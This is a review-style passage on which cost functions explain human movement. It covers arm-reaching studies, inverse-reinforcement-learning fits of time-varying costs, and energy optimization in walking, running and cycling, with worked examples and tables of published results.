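The vertical bar helps distinguish the cost formulas because they predict that people will touch it at different heights. *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* reports 2,000 reaches by 20 people, who sat with the bar in front of them at 85% of arm's length. Starting from five different postures, they looked at the bar, closed their eyes and touched it quickly. The researchers looked for the weighted sum of eight published costs that best reproduced each person's average movements. For every set of weights they tried, a program computed the optimal reach from each posture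 and compared it with the recorded one. In total, they solved about 10,000 of these optimization problems.

The absolute work of the joint torques, which counts mechanical energy as spent whether the muscles drive the arm or brake it, made up about 40% of the total cost on average. Smoothness of the joint angles made up about 35%. This mixture clearly described 15 of the 20 people.

Only the mixture of energy and joint-smoothness costs roughly predicted both the height of the touch and the curve of the path. Minimizing the joint-smoothness cost alone predicted the height best, to within about 5 centimetres, compared with 8 for the mixture and 11 for energy alone. But from two of the starting postures it predicted paths that bowed well below the straight line, whereas people's paths were straight or bowed slightly above it. Minimizing energy alone predicted paths that bowed too far above the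 line.

A later study with a similar method, *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* (2016), gives less support for mixtures of costs. Predictions from the composite cost were off from the recorded hand positions by 5.5 centimetres on average, and those from a purely kinematic cost, which depends only on the motion and not on forces, were off by 6.2. The difference was not statistically significant. Predictions from energy alone were off by 15.5 centimetres.

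The strongest evidence that energy matters comes from fast vertical movements. Squared torque barely increases as torque first rises from zero, but absolute work increases in proportion to torque, and most steeply when the joint is turning fastest. Minimizing absolute work therefore favors switching the muscles off completely for a moment near peak speed. Berret and colleagues proved in 2008 that fast movements that minimize such a cost contain this silent period, and that costs without a kink at zero torque, including jerk and torque change, cannot produce one. When they recorded the electrical activity of opposing arm muscles, both briefly fell silent in mid-movement. The proof depends on the assumption that people minimize something, but if they do, the silence is hard to explain without a term like work.

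The effect of gravity on arm movements also suggests that people minimize work, not only jerk. The cost function used in 2008, absolute work plus squared acceleration, predicts that speed peaks at 47% of the duration in an upward movement and at 53% in a downward one, because letting gravity help slow the arm on the way up and speed it up on the way down lowers the total. Experiments have found an asymmetry in the same direction, and it is much weaker in microgravity. *Direction-dependent arm kinematics reveal optimal integration of gravity cues* (2016) explains that the timing would be the same in every direction if people minimized jerk alone, but would vary with direction if they also minimized work.

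### The cheaper path that nobody took

If people minimize energy when they reach, they should change their path when another one starts to take less energy. Kistemaker, Wong and Gribble tested this in *The central nervous system does not minimize energy cost in arm movements* (2010). Their subjects held the handle of a robot that resisted their usual, nearly straight path more than another path. After long exposure, the subjects still moved as they did without the robot's forces, and so used much more energy than they needed to. Even after the experimenters had them practise the path that took the least energy, they returned to their usual one when they were free to choose.

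The 2014 experiment extended this to other costs. Forty-nine right-handed men made 30-centimetre reaches toward and away from the body in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The robot resisted them less if they curved to the right. Its peak force averaged about 35 newtons at one setting and 46 at the other, roughly the weight of 3.5 and 4.7 kilograms. The table gives the change in the path's largest sideways deviation, in millimetres to the right.

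| Cost that people might minimize | Medium force | Strong force |
|---|---|---|
| Squared muscle force | 98.0 | 124.4 |
| Squared muscle activation | 35.4 | 47.4 |
| Torque change | 7.7 | 22.1 |
| Jerk | 0 | 0 |
| Measured change | −0.2 | −1.5 |

Neither measured change differed significantly from zero. The subjects noticed the forces, since they reported getting tired, and they were able to change their path. When the computer bent the visible path to the left, they moved 9.0 millimetres to the right under the strong force. When it bent the path to the right, they moved 9.5 millimetres to the left, which made the reach take more effort. On average, they corrected for 28% of the visual distortion.

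Kistemaker and colleagues reproduced all this with a cost that combined the jerk of the visible hand path with the jerk of the actual joints. They chose the relative weight to fit the data, but giving the two equal importance at the outset led to nearly the same weight. They conclude that the brain first plans the path by geometry alone, then works out the muscle activity in a separate step. They add that any other geometrical rule that predicts ordinary reaches would have done as well as jerk.

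### What smoothness saves in energy

Wong and colleagues asked whether jerky movement uses more energy. A muscle contracts when calcium is released inside its cells and relaxes when the cells pump the calcium away, which takes energy. They therefore expected a muscle to use more energy the faster its force rises and falls, even if it does no more mechanical work.

To isolate this cost, they had ten people rest both arms in a robotic frame and swing them from side to side in time with a metronome. For a swing of amplitude A at frequency f, the torque grows as A × f² and the mechanical power as A² × f³. The power stays constant if the amplitude shrinks as f^(−3/2). The torque then grows only as f^(1/2), but its rate of change grows as f^(3/2). If each swing has a cost proportional to this rate, the cost per second should grow as f^(5/2), because there are f swings per second.

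The conditions ranged from 0.58 swings per second with an amplitude of 12.5 degrees to 1.36 swings per second with an amplitude of 3.5 degrees. Across this range, oxygen measurements showed that energy use above the level of quiet sitting rose from 5.3 to 19.0 watts. Mechanical work accounted for about 5 watts throughout, which leaves almost nothing for changing force at the lowest frequency and about 14 watts at the highest. The hand moved more slowly at higher frequencies because the swings were so short, so hand speed cannot explain the rise. A standard computer model of muscle energy overestimated energy use by up to six times and predicted a rise of 42%, while actual energy use more than tripled.

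Peak jerk in the fastest condition was about 3.6 times that in the slowest, so the jerkier movement did use more energy. But the experiment compared quick, short swings with slow, long ones, not a smooth and a jerky reach between the same two points in the same time. Any conclusion about that second comparison rests on the formula, which the team fitted to the swings and then applied to single reaches. The oxygen figures also cover the whole body, so processes other than calcium pumping may have contributed.

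For single reaches, the formula predicts the familiar bell-shaped speed profile. With a penalty for time added, it also predicts that durations grow with distance, roughly as people's do. Minimum jerk cannot predict this. Wong and colleagues set the penalty at 25 joules per second to match people's average speed, so only the growth with distance tests the formula. They do not claim that the formula replaces minimum variance, which predicts much the same reaches. They suggest that accuracy may govern fast and precise movements, while energy may govern slower ones.

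### How people can ignore energy and still save it

Wong and colleagues measured the energy used in reaching and showed that the reach needing the least energy looks like people's usual smooth reach. They did not change how much energy different paths needed to see whether people would switch. When Kistemaker and colleagues made that change, people passed up a path that needed less energy. The two results are compatible because the experiments answer different questions.

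A person who always moves smoothly will also save energy when smooth movement requires little of it, as it does for an unloaded arm. Kistemaker and colleagues make this point too. In their simulations with the robot off, the path with the least jerk was very similar to the paths with the least effort, fatigue or energy. People may even prefer smooth movement because it saved energy over their lifetimes or over the course of evolution, and keep that preference when a robot makes smooth movement waste energy. None of these experiments tests that idea, but it would explain why people make use of gravity, which has acted on their arms since birth, but not of a force they first encountered in the experiment.

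Energy may also affect parts of the movement that the robot experiments held constant. Their subjects had to arrive within a set time, so they could not save energy by slowing down, but they could still save it by relaxing unneeded muscles without changing the path. Consistent with this, Kistemaker and colleagues cite oxygen measurements showing that people who reach against a robot's forces soon recover their usual path, while their energy use keeps falling for longer. Effort may also influence where people choose to move. *Load emphasizes muscle effort minimization during selection of arm movement direction* reports that effort influences this choice when the arm carries a load, although the same group's earlier experiments on preferred directions had not supported such an influence.

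If people mostly follow a rule of smoothness, a robot that imitates them learns a rule that suits human muscles. An electric motor doesn't use energy to pump calcium as muscles do, so the rule won't necessarily save it the same amount of energy.

### Costs that change during a reach

All these formulas keep the same weights throughout a reach. People might instead care first about a gentle start, then speed, then stopping accurately. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea on the recordings of reaches to the vertical bar. They divided each reach into sections and gave each section its own weights for seven costs, including energy, joint acceleration and torque change. They fitted the weights to ten reaches from each posture by one person, then tested them on ten other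 reaches by that person and twenty by somebody else. The table gives the typical joint-angle error in degrees.

| Sections | Weights per posture | Reaches used for fitting | Same person, new reaches | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 42 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 56 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

Most of the gain from using six sections carried over to the second person, so the extra weights captured more than the first person's quirks. Going from six sections to eight improved the fit for the first person but slightly worsened it for the second, as expected if the model was starting to fit individual habits. However, the last column covers only one person, so a difference of 0.3 degrees means little.

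In a later, larger study, *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) used 15 of the subjects and let the weights change every two samples. With separate weights for each person and posture, the error averaged 9.6 degrees, compared with 15.4 for the fixed weights from 2011. The paper reports an improvement of about 27% from a single set of weights fitted to everybody, but the errors it lists for the five postures average 12.5 degrees, only about a fifth below 15.4. Every subject supplied some of the reaches used for fitting, so the result does not show how well the shared weights would predict a new person's reaches.

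Letting the weights change may not explain all of the improvement. In the 2025 study, fixed weights fitted with the new method reduced the error to 10 or 11 degrees, though for only two people. The 2011 weights were also at a disadvantage, because they were chosen to match the path of the finger but the newer studies scored them on joint angles over time.

In both studies, joint acceleration was the dominant term, with its largest weights at the start and end of the reach. Torque change made a smaller contribution in the middle in the 2026 study. Energy contributed little in either study, although it had contributed the most in a 2011 analysis of the same recordings. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that the 2011 fit was too poor to show which costs people were minimizing, and that the way it scaled the weights may have favoured energy. Either way, energy's estimated importance depended heavily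 on the method of analysis.

A better fit from changing weights is weak evidence for a principle, because such weights can make almost any reach optimal. Take a single joint and a cost with only one term, squared acceleration, whose weight w may vary during the movement. Of all the movements that cover a given distance in a given time and begin and end at rest, the cheapest is the one for which

w × acceleration = a straight line in time

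The acceleration in Flash and Hogan's reach is proportional to s × (1 − s) × (1 − 2s), and 1 − 2s is a straight line. So the reach that minimizes jerk is also exactly optimal for acceleration if the weight w is 1/(s × (1 − s)). This weight is 4 at the midpoint, about 11 one tenth of the way through, and even larger closer to either end. For other single-joint reaches that speed up once and slow down once, a suitable weight is a straight line that crosses zero at the moment of peak speed, divided by the recorded acceleration.

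Any reach that starts and stops gently should therefore produce high weights at both ends, whatever the person was minimizing. The real analyses are more complicated, with two joints and seven terms, but they also have more freedom to fit the data. A 0.7-second reach recorded 100 times a second has 35 sections of two samples each, and thus 245 weights. Successfully predicting a second person's reaches shows that people's reaches share a pattern in time, but not that the weights describe what people care about, because the average of the first person's reaches might have predicted the second person's just as well.

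Altered conditions would test the fitted costs more severely, as they did the older formulas. When Kistemaker's robot pushes on the hand, a cost based only on joint acceleration predicts no sideways shift, which is close to what the subjects did. A cost that gives any weight to torque change predicts some shift to the right, which an experiment could look for.

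## Which costs people minimize when they walk and run

The people who reached against Kistemaker's robot kept to their usual path even though another would have taken less energy. A reach lasts only half a second, so each one wastes little energy, but a walk can take a thousand steps or more, so small savings add up. If people save energy in any movement, we should expect them to save it when they walk, and physiologists have been looking for such savings for nearly a century.

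### Measuring the energy of a walk

The walker wears a mask that records how much oxygen the body takes in and how much carbon dioxide it gives off. The usual conversion to energy, the Brockway equation, is roughly

power in watts = (16.6 × oxygen + 4.5 × carbon dioxide) / 60

with both gases in millilitres per minute. A walker who takes in 1,000 millilitres of oxygen a minute and gives off 850 of carbon dioxide therefore uses about 340 watts.

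Breathing lags behind the muscles and varies from breath to breath, so a single measurement of energy use takes minutes. In *Human-in-the-loop optimization of wearable device parameters*, Díaz, De Bock and colleagues (2024) had ten people walk on a treadmill at nine step rates, from 25% below their usual rate to 25% above it. Each walk lasted five minutes, and the team calculated energy use from only the last three.

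In such experiments, energy use plotted against step rate forms a shallow U-shaped curve. At a fixed speed, a low step rate requires long steps, so the body loses more energy at each landing and the legs have to push off harder to replace it. A high step rate takes more energy to swing the legs more often. The rate that uses the least energy lies in between, close to the one people choose. Felt, Selinger and colleagues (2015), in *Body-In-The-Loop*, estimated this rate in three ways, and on average each estimate fell within 1% of the preferred rate. The standard deviation was 4–5%, so the match is much closer for the group average than for individuals.

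Walking speed has an optimum for a different reason. Ralston showed in 1958 that, over ordinary walking speeds, power rises with the square of the speed v:

power = b + m × v²

The constant b is the power that remains when one extends the curve down to zero speed, and much of it is energy the body would use at rest. Dividing by speed gives the energy for each metre:

energy per metre = b/v + m × v

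As a person walks faster, each metre takes less time, so the fixed rate b adds less energy per metre, but the speed-dependent part increases. The total energy per metre is lowest at v = √(b/m), where the two parts are equal.

### How little a visible change costs

In one set of published measurements, b is 2.4 kilocalories a minute, or 167 watts, and the speed that uses the least energy per metre is 3.5 miles per hour, or 1.56 metres per second. These make m about 68, and the formula then gives the following values.

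| Speed (metres per second) | Power (watts) | Energy per metre (joules) | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 211 | 264 | 23% |
| 1.00 | 236 | 236 | 10% |
| 1.25 | 274 | 219 | 2.5% |
| 1.56 | 335 | 214 | 0% |

A rater may reliably notice a difference in walking speed that hardly affects energy use. Anyone can see the difference between 1.56 and 1.25 metres per second. Over a kilometre, the slower walker takes more than two and a half minutes longer but uses only about 5 kilojoules more, the energy in a third of a gram of sugar.

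The flat curve also makes it hard to show that people choose the speed that takes the least energy per metre, because many speeds take nearly as little. Researchers also disagree about whether to include the energy the body uses at rest. If they subtract it, the optimal speed in the same measurements drops to 2.25 miles per hour, or 1.0 metre per second. McAllister, Chen and Selinger (2025), in their review *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion*, report that most studies find preferred speeds close to the optimum for total energy, but others find them close to the optimum without resting energy. They acknowledge that with two possible optima and noisy measurements, a fairly wide range of speeds could count as optimal.

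Step rate does not have this problem. At a fixed speed, resting energy adds the same amount per second at every step rate, so subtracting it does not change which step rate uses the least energy.

### An exoskeleton that moves the optimum

A match between the step rates people prefer and those that use the least energy could come from evolution or years of practice, rather than from people adjusting their steps to save energy during the experiment. In *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) tested whether people look for the minimum as they walk by changing which step rate used the least energy. Their subjects wore a light robotic exoskeleton that resisted the bending and straightening of the knees. In one setting, the resistance grew with step rate, so slower steps used the least energy, and in the other it grew as step rate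 fell, so faster steps did. Each subject walked with both settings, on separate days and in random order, on a treadmill at 1.25 metres per second.

With the resistance off, the subjects averaged 1.8 steps per second. When the experimenters turned it on, the subjects kept their old rate for 12 minutes, although a small change would have saved energy. The experimenters then led them through a wide range of step rates for 15 minutes, partly with a metronome. When the subjects could choose again, they immediately moved toward the rate that now used the least energy.

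To check that this preference lasted, the experimenters had participants follow a metronome for six minutes at 10% above their original rate and for six minutes at 10% below it, and let them walk freely for 12 minutes after each. The table gives the final preferred rates and the savings, with standard deviations.

| | Slower steps cheapest | Faster steps cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Change in preferred step rate | −5.7% ± 3.9 | +6.9% ± 4.3 |
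| Energy saved compared with the old rate | 8.1% ± 7.0 | 4.0% ± 3.8 |

The subjects changed their step rate from 1.8 steps per second to about 1.70 or 1.92. Stepping 5% faster or slower than the new rate brought no further saving, so on average they had reached or nearly reached the minimum. But the savings varied by almost as much as their average size, so some people probably saved very little.

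The metronome held the subjects at a rate with high resistance. When it stopped, every subject passed the old rate within 10 seconds on the way to the new one. The body's known direct sensors of energy use are probably too slow to guide such a quick change. Selinger and colleagues conclude that the subjects had learned to predict which rate would use the least energy. When the resistance was turned off at the end, the subjects kept the new rate for some minutes, even though it no longer saved energy.

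The researchers chose the forces so that the step rate that took the least energy was not the one with the least resistance. Subjects who came off the metronome at a rate with low resistance moved to one with more resistance because walking there took less energy overall, so they were not simply avoiding the resistance.

This is much stronger evidence for energy saving than the reaching experiments provided. The walkers still needed someone to guide them through different gaits first, though, and in some later set-ups people adapted less clearly when the energy minimum moved. Abram, Selinger and Donelan (2019) changed which step width used the least energy. Their subjects adopted a new width that saved about 14% of their energy, though it was slightly narrower than the optimal width.

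McAllister and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which the treadmill's speed depended on how unevenly people stepped, so that uneven steps used less energy than even ones. People switched to uneven steps. An observer who took an even gait as a sign of efficiency would have wrongly judged that these walkers had become less efficient.

### Energy or something that goes with it

Selinger and colleagues could not rule out that their subjects were minimizing something other than energy use, but any alternative would have to shift step rates in the same directions and by about the same amounts. A leading candidate is muscle activation, or how strongly the nervous system drives the muscles. In ordinary walking, muscle activation rises and falls with energy use, and the brain could track it almost immediately through the commands it sends.

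An experiment that McAllister and colleagues review makes it less likely that people monitor their energy use through their blood. The experimenters varied the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the air walkers breathed according to their step rate. This created a false energy minimum away from the usual rate without changing how much energy walking actually used. The walkers breathed much harder and felt they were working harder, but they kept their usual step rate. They may have relied on signals from their muscles instead.

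Minimizing muscle activation can conflict with minimizing energy use when a gait loads a few muscles heavily. In *Humans trade off whole-body energy cost to avoid overburdening muscles while walking*, ten people chose between walking in a crouch and walking up a slope. All ten preferred the slope at grades of up to 12%, seven still did at 18%, and all ten chose the crouch at 24%. People chose the slope even when it used more energy than the crouch. McAllister and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to spare tired muscles or avoid an unfamiliar way of moving.

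A robot that copies people would also copy this kind of compromise. Avoiding a crouch might help the robot too, for example if its knee motor overheats. But if its weakest motor is in the ankle, sparing the knee could strain that motor more.

### What a second is worth

People walk faster when they are late, so they must care about time as well as energy. Suppose a walker treats each second as worth c joules. The total to minimize for each metre is then

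(b + c)/v + m × v

and the best speed rises to √((b + c)/m). With the values used above and c at 20 joules, the best speed is 1.66 metres per second instead of 1.56. The walker saves 35 seconds on every kilometre and uses only about a third of a kilojoule more. Near the bottom of such a flat curve, time is very cheap to buy.

A preferred speed alone isn't enough to determine the value of time, because the formula adds c to b, which includes resting energy. Resting energy was about 98 watts in these measurements. A person who minimizes total energy and doesn't care about time therefore walks at the same speed, 1.56 metres per second, as a person who counts only the energy that walking adds and values each second at 98 joules. Ng and Russell found this ambiguity in inferred rewards, and it remains even in a formula with three constants.

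Commuting helps to separate the value of time from resting energy use. Resting energy use doesn't rise on the way to work, but McAllister and colleagues report that people tracked in daily life walked faster when they were commuting. Short walks also help. Someone minimizing only energy per metre, as measured at steady speeds, would start at the most efficient speed and hold it until the end. Real walkers speed up and slow down gradually, so a graph of their speed forms an arch. Carlisle and Kuo (2023) reproduced the arch with a computer model of walking that minimizes energy plus a penalty proportional to time. Changing the size of that penalty also let them explain why some people walk faster than others.

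Summerside, Kram and Ahmed (2018) had people choose between walking to one marker and running to another. Neither energy nor time alone could account for the group's choices.

When an experimenter fixes the time people have to cover a distance, energy use is a good predictor of how they move. *The Landscape of Movement Control in Locomotion* describes an experiment in which people had to cover about 120 metres and arrive exactly as a timer reached zero. They walked when they had plenty of time, ran when they had very little, and mixed the two at intermediate speeds, which saves energy. Suppose that walking at 1.8 metres per second takes 6 watts per kilogram, running at 2.8 takes 10.5, and either gait takes 9 at a steady 2.3. Someone who walks for half the time and runs for the other half, at those speeds, also averages 2.3 metres per second but uses only 8.25 watts per kilogram. *Overground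 gait transitions are not sharp but involve gradually changing walk-run mixtures* (2025) extends the finding to distances of 800 and 2,400 metres. A treadmill prevents such mixing because it sets the speed at every moment.

### Turns, holes and curves in the air

People get so much practice at walking steadily in a straight line that they might save energy only then, so some experiments have tested less regular tasks. In one that McAllister and colleagues describe, researchers measured energy use while people walked in circles of different sizes at set speeds, then calculated which speeds and routes would use the least energy on other walks. People slowed down for turns about as much as predicted. They also took longer routes when these used less energy than a short route with a sharp turn. An onlooker might well have assumed that people slowed down to avoid falling.

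Daniels and Burn, in *Human locomotion over obstacles reveals real-time prediction of energy expenditure*, had people cross holes in the ground, either by stepping over them or by stepping down and up again. The holes were between about half a leg length and slightly more than one leg length long, and between a tenth and a half of a leg length deep. People generally chose the way that used less energy. They had to decide before they reached the hole, so they must have estimated by eye how much energy each way would take. Since people can do this for their own next step, it is more plausible that they could do it for somebody else's, but the experiment did not test this.

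The evidence from unfamiliar movements is weaker. In *Humans use minimum cost movements in a whole-body task*, Liu and Ballard (2021) used recordings of people in virtual-reality headsets who traced nine large curves in the air, stepping around as needed. The participants adopted very similar postures, although nobody told them how to hold their bodies. Liu and Ballard used a computer model to calculate the mechanical work at each joint. They ran it on the recordings of the five people it fitted best, then on slightly altered versions. Raising the right elbow by 5 centimetres increased the average work for all nine curves. Shifting the curves 5 centimetres to the left or right also increased it in most cases, although one curve took less work after a shift to the left.

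These figures come from a model, not from oxygen measurements. The alterations could also add work to any recorded movement, economical or not, because raising the elbow while leaving the shoulder and hand in place may make the model's joints work against one another. The result is consistent with energy saving, but people who had merely learned similar habits might also have produced it.

### Runners with different styles

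According to McAllister and colleagues, running a kilometre takes the least energy at about the pace runners say they could comfortably keep up for an hour, though this minimum is shallower than the one for walking. Before more careful measurements revealed it, physiologists had believed for decades that the energy was the same at any speed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reported that among nine experienced amateurs, the most efficient speed averaged 8.3 miles per hour for men and 6.5 for women. Larger and taller runners were generally most efficient at faster speeds.

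Runners also choose step rates close to the one that uses the least energy. *Effects of stride frequency and foot position* puts that rate at 85 to 90 strides a minute, or 170 to 180 steps, over a wide range of speeds and regardless of body mass or leg length. If that rate followed the natural swing of the leg, as one of the candidate costs considered earlier implies, it should be 6% higher for 80-centimetre legs than for 90-centimetre ones. The reported range is about 6% wide, so the effect would be easy to miss among adults.

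Many researchers explain these matches by self-optimization, the idea that runners gradually settle into the technique that uses the least energy for their bodies. McAllister and colleagues cite some evidence that experienced runners have a clearer optimum speed, as one would expect if practice refines it, but they know of no study that has tested this directly by training people.

If bodies differ, self-optimization should produce different styles that are about equally economical. A comparison of 84 trained runners at 11, 12 and 13 kilometres per hour found this pattern. A computer program identified two groups from the runners' joint angles, stride rate and the share of each stride that a foot spent on the ground. Runners in one group tilted the pelvis further forward, bent more at the hips and spent less time on the ground. The groups did not differ significantly in running economy (the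 energy a runner uses per kilogram of body mass at a given speed), training or 10-kilometre times.

The comparison could have missed a small difference, and it did not test whether any runner had found the most economical technique for their own body. But it counts against the idea that everyone should copy one economical style. A rater who preferred an upright pelvis would have sorted these runners consistently, and a reward model could have learned to predict the rater's choices, without either identifying the more economical group.

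Across many studies, runners whose bodies rise and fall less with each stride tend to use less energy, though the association is only moderate. Higher step rates are also associated with lower energy use, but only weakly. Coaches who rank runners by eye can use these visible cues, but no single feature is enough to judge a runner's energy use.

### An optimum for one body and its equipment

People save energy when they walk and run, but they also care about time and about sparing particular muscles. How much energy they save depends on the body and on whatever is attached to it. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, older adults wearing an exoskeleton with assistance tuned to each wearer chose to walk 7.8% faster than when the same device gave no help, and they used 25% less energy per unit of distance. Compared with walking in normal shoes, they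 were 3.6% faster and used 15.6% less energy per unit of distance, but neither difference was statistically significant. Much of the gain therefore made up for the burden of wearing the device.

Gravity also affects which gait takes the least energy. Astronauts on the moon broke into a kind of run at speeds where people on Earth would walk, because running took less energy in weak gravity. On Earth, that gait at those speeds would look odd and waste energy.

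Selinger's exoskeleton experiment supports the same point. The same people walked at the same speed on the same treadmill, but their preferred step rates differed by 13% between two settings for how a motor resisted their knees. A recording made with one setting would be a poor model for someone walking with the other, and a humanoid robot differs from a person by far more than a motor at the knee.

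## Experiments in which human movement falls short of an optimum

Selinger's walkers found the step rate that used the least energy only after someone had guided them through other rates. In other experiments, people kept using a movement that took more energy or earned fewer points than another they could have made. A machine that copies people also copies these shortfalls, and whether that matters depends on the cause. Some people use extra energy to get another benefit, such as a steadier gait, which the machine may also need. Others have never found the better movement or misjudge the odds of a bad outcome, and copying them has no benefit for a machine.

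### Spending energy on something else

Gravity supplies part of the energy for walking downhill, so a walker could save effort by letting the body roll forward. Hunter, Hendrix and Dean (2010), in *The cost of walking downhill*, had twelve people walk at 1.25 metres per second on the level and down slopes of 5, 10 and 15%. On each slope they walked once normally and once after being told to relax their muscles and let gravity help as much as possible. The relaxed gait used less energy on the steeper slopes, but the time from one stride to the next varied more, which the researchers took as a sign of lower stability. They concluded that people prefer a steadier downhill gait even though it uses more energy. According to McAllister and colleagues, no known instruction reduces the energy healthy people use to walk on level ground.

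A follow-up from the same laboratory did not confirm that stability is the reason, though it is a plausible one. Monsch, Franz and Dean (2012), in *The effects of gait strategy on metabolic rate and indicators of stability*, had people walk downhill with gaits ranging from risky to conservative, either by instructing them or by threatening to disturb their balance. Careful walkers took shorter, quicker strides and used more energy. If the extra energy had made them more stable, the measures of stability should have improved, but one of them, which tracks how fast small deviations in the forward direction grow, got worse. Either caution does not make people more stable or this measure does not capture what makes them fall. The careful walkers were healthy, yet they also showed several gait changes that researchers had linked to a higher risk of falling. Monsch and colleagues suggest that such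 changes may be a response to danger rather than a cause of it. An onlooker who associates short, quick steps with frailty could therefore misjudge a cautious gait as unsafe.

Experiments that vary the danger itself give better evidence that people use extra energy to stay safe. *Postural threat during walking* reports that walking takes more energy when a challenge to balance is combined with serious consequences for losing it. In *Humans prioritize walking efficiency or walking stability based on environmental risk*, Kulkarni, Cui and colleagues (2023) compared 20 young adults on a clear walkway and on one with an obstacle. During a step the body swings over the standing leg like an upside-down pendulum, and letting it fall freely into the next step saves muscle work but leaves less margin if something pushes the walker forward. The subjects used the free fall on the clear walkway and favoured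 stability near the obstacle. A robot that learned only from recordings on clear floors would pick up the energy-saving gait but not the adjustment people make near obstacles.

### Switching to a run too early

Walking uses less energy per metre than running at low speeds, but more at high speeds. To find the speed at which the two use the same amount, Abe, Fukuoka and Horiuchi (2019), in *Why do we transition from walking to running?*, measured 13 young men's energy use per metre and fitted a curve to the walking data and a straight line to the running data. Someone who cared only about energy would change gait at the speed where the two lines cross.

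Hreljac found in 1993 that people on a treadmill switched from walking to running at about 2.1 metres per second, although running used less energy than walking only above about 2.2. The difference was statistically reliable, and it became a standard argument against the idea that energy determines how people move. But switching this early uses little extra energy, because walking and running use nearly the same amount at speeds close to 2.2 metres per second. McAllister and colleagues put the usual gap at about 5% in speed and the extra energy at 1–2%.

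They also doubt that the gap exists outside the laboratory. The gap depends on whether the treadmill is speeding up or slowing down, and experiments on ordinary ground do not reproduce it. A person on an accelerating treadmill has a reason to start running early, since the belt will soon be too fast for walking. In *Energetic cost of locomotion closely aligns with the preferred uphill walk–run transition*, Finiel, Carron and colleagues (2026) made the slope gentler as the belt went faster, so that their 17 trained runners always climbed 800 metres an hour. The runners changed gait at 1.76 metres per second on average, close to the crossing point. The early switch is thus weak evidence for a hidden cost, nor is it strong evidence of a mistake, because a difference of 1–2% would be hard for anyone to notice.

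### Pedalling faster than necessary

Cyclists deviate much further from the energy optimum. In one experiment that McAllister and colleagues review, riders on a stationary bicycle produced 200 watts and chose a pedalling rate they could comfortably keep up for more than an hour. The rate that used the least energy was about half that. The riders still used only about 5% more energy than they needed, because the energy curve is as flat here as it is for walking speed.

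What they gained can be read from the relation

power = torque at the pedals × pedalling rate

At 200 watts, a rider who turns the pedals 80 times a minute has to apply an average torque of 24 newton-metres, compared with 48 at 40 turns a minute. Pedalling faster than the rate that uses the least energy therefore reduces the force of each push. Consistent with this, *The effects of crank power and cadence on muscle fascicle shortening velocity* cites studies in which muscle activity per turn of the pedals was lowest at 80 to 90 turns a minute, which is close to the rate people choose. *Effect of Cycling Cadence on Neuromuscular Function* gives that rate as about 80 for active recreational riders and more than 90 for professionals.

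If riders are sparing their muscles, they should also prefer to pedal faster as they produce more power, because the pedalling rate that minimizes muscle activity rises with power. This prediction does not follow from the idea that they are saving energy. Researchers would need to test it rider by rider, since even the most economical rate is uncertain. *How to assess performance in cycling* lists published values for that rate of about 50 and about 63 revolutions per minute, and of 90 to 105 for professionals. If the last range is right, professionals may not fall short of the energy optimum. On long rides, the preferred rate and the most economical rate move closer together, which could mean that riders slowly find the optimum or that energy matters more to them as they tire.

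In all of these cases people know the alternatives well. Everyone has walked down hills both stiffly and loosely, and a cyclist with gears tries dozens of pedalling rates on every ride. Ignorance therefore probably doesn't explain the shortfall in cycling, where people's movement is furthest from the optimum. It is a much more plausible explanation when experimenters create a gait that uses less energy but that nobody has tried.

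### Cheaper gaits that walkers do not look for

Selinger's subjects walked on a treadmill, where steps vary little. People vary their steps more on ordinary ground, and might by chance find a gait that uses less energy. Wong, Selinger and Donelan (2019), in *Is natural variability in gait sufficient to initiate spontaneous energy optimization*, tested this outdoors with the same kind of knee exoskeleton, whose resistance grew with step rate. Ten people wore it for a lap of an athletics track and then along three paths with bends and slopes, 2 kilometres in all. Between these stretches they returned to the same flat, straight section, where the researchers compared their gait with how they had walked at the start.

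On a later day the researchers measured energy use indoors at several combinations of speed and step rate to find each person's optimum, the combination that used the least energy per metre. It used 8.0% less than the gait they had started with and differed from it by only about 4% in both speed and step rate. The subjects' step rate had varied 3.7 times as much on the paths as on a treadmill, and on average 451 of their roughly 2,500 steps fell within 2% of the optimum. Yet their step rate was 121.7 steps a minute at the start and 121.9 at the end, and their speed changed just as little. The optimum would have used 6.4% less energy than their final gait.

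Perhaps the saving was too small to notice amid the normal variation in walking. Simha, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Increasing the gradient of energetic cost does not initiate adaptation* by making the difference in energy use larger. Cables attached to a hip belt pulled 11 treadmill walkers backward when they took quick steps and forward when they took slow ones. The team used three settings that required the same energy at a walker's usual step rate but differed in how steeply energy use rose and fell around it. The natural variation in their steps exposed the walkers to differences in energy use of 3.6% at the shallow setting, 7.2% at the middle one and 10.2% at the steep one.

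Participants did not change their step rate in any of the three settings. A metronome then held them for a time at a slower rate that used less energy. After it stopped, they kept stepping more slowly and used 4.8% less energy. They had already been able to feel or learn the difference, but they needed a prompt to start looking for a better rate.

One reason is that a walker who notices an easy step cannot tell what made it easy. The step may have been slower and wider than the last, with the knee straighter and the foot lower, and the ground may have begun to slope downward. Wong and colleagues think walkers need many steps in each new setting to work out which change made the step easier. The metronome helps by making one change and maintaining it.

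Trying new gaits also uses extra energy when someone already walks well, since nearly every change will make their gait worse. Suppose that the search takes 10 minutes and uses 3% more energy, and that a better gait would save 5% for the remaining 50 minutes of a walk. The search uses 10 × 3 = 30 extra units of energy, and success saves 50 × 5 = 250, so searching saves energy on average only if the chance of finding a better gait is above 30/250, or 12%. The real chance on any given walk is far lower, because walking conditions seldom change as abruptly as they do when an experiment puts a motor on each knee. Sticking to a habit may thus be a good policy over a lifetime, even if it leaves a person 6% short of the optimum on the day of the experiment.

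That defence hardly applies to a robot. Its body is new and unlike any person's, so some other gait is likely to suit it better, and it can try millions of steps in simulation without getting tired.

### Muscles that keep working after they stop helping

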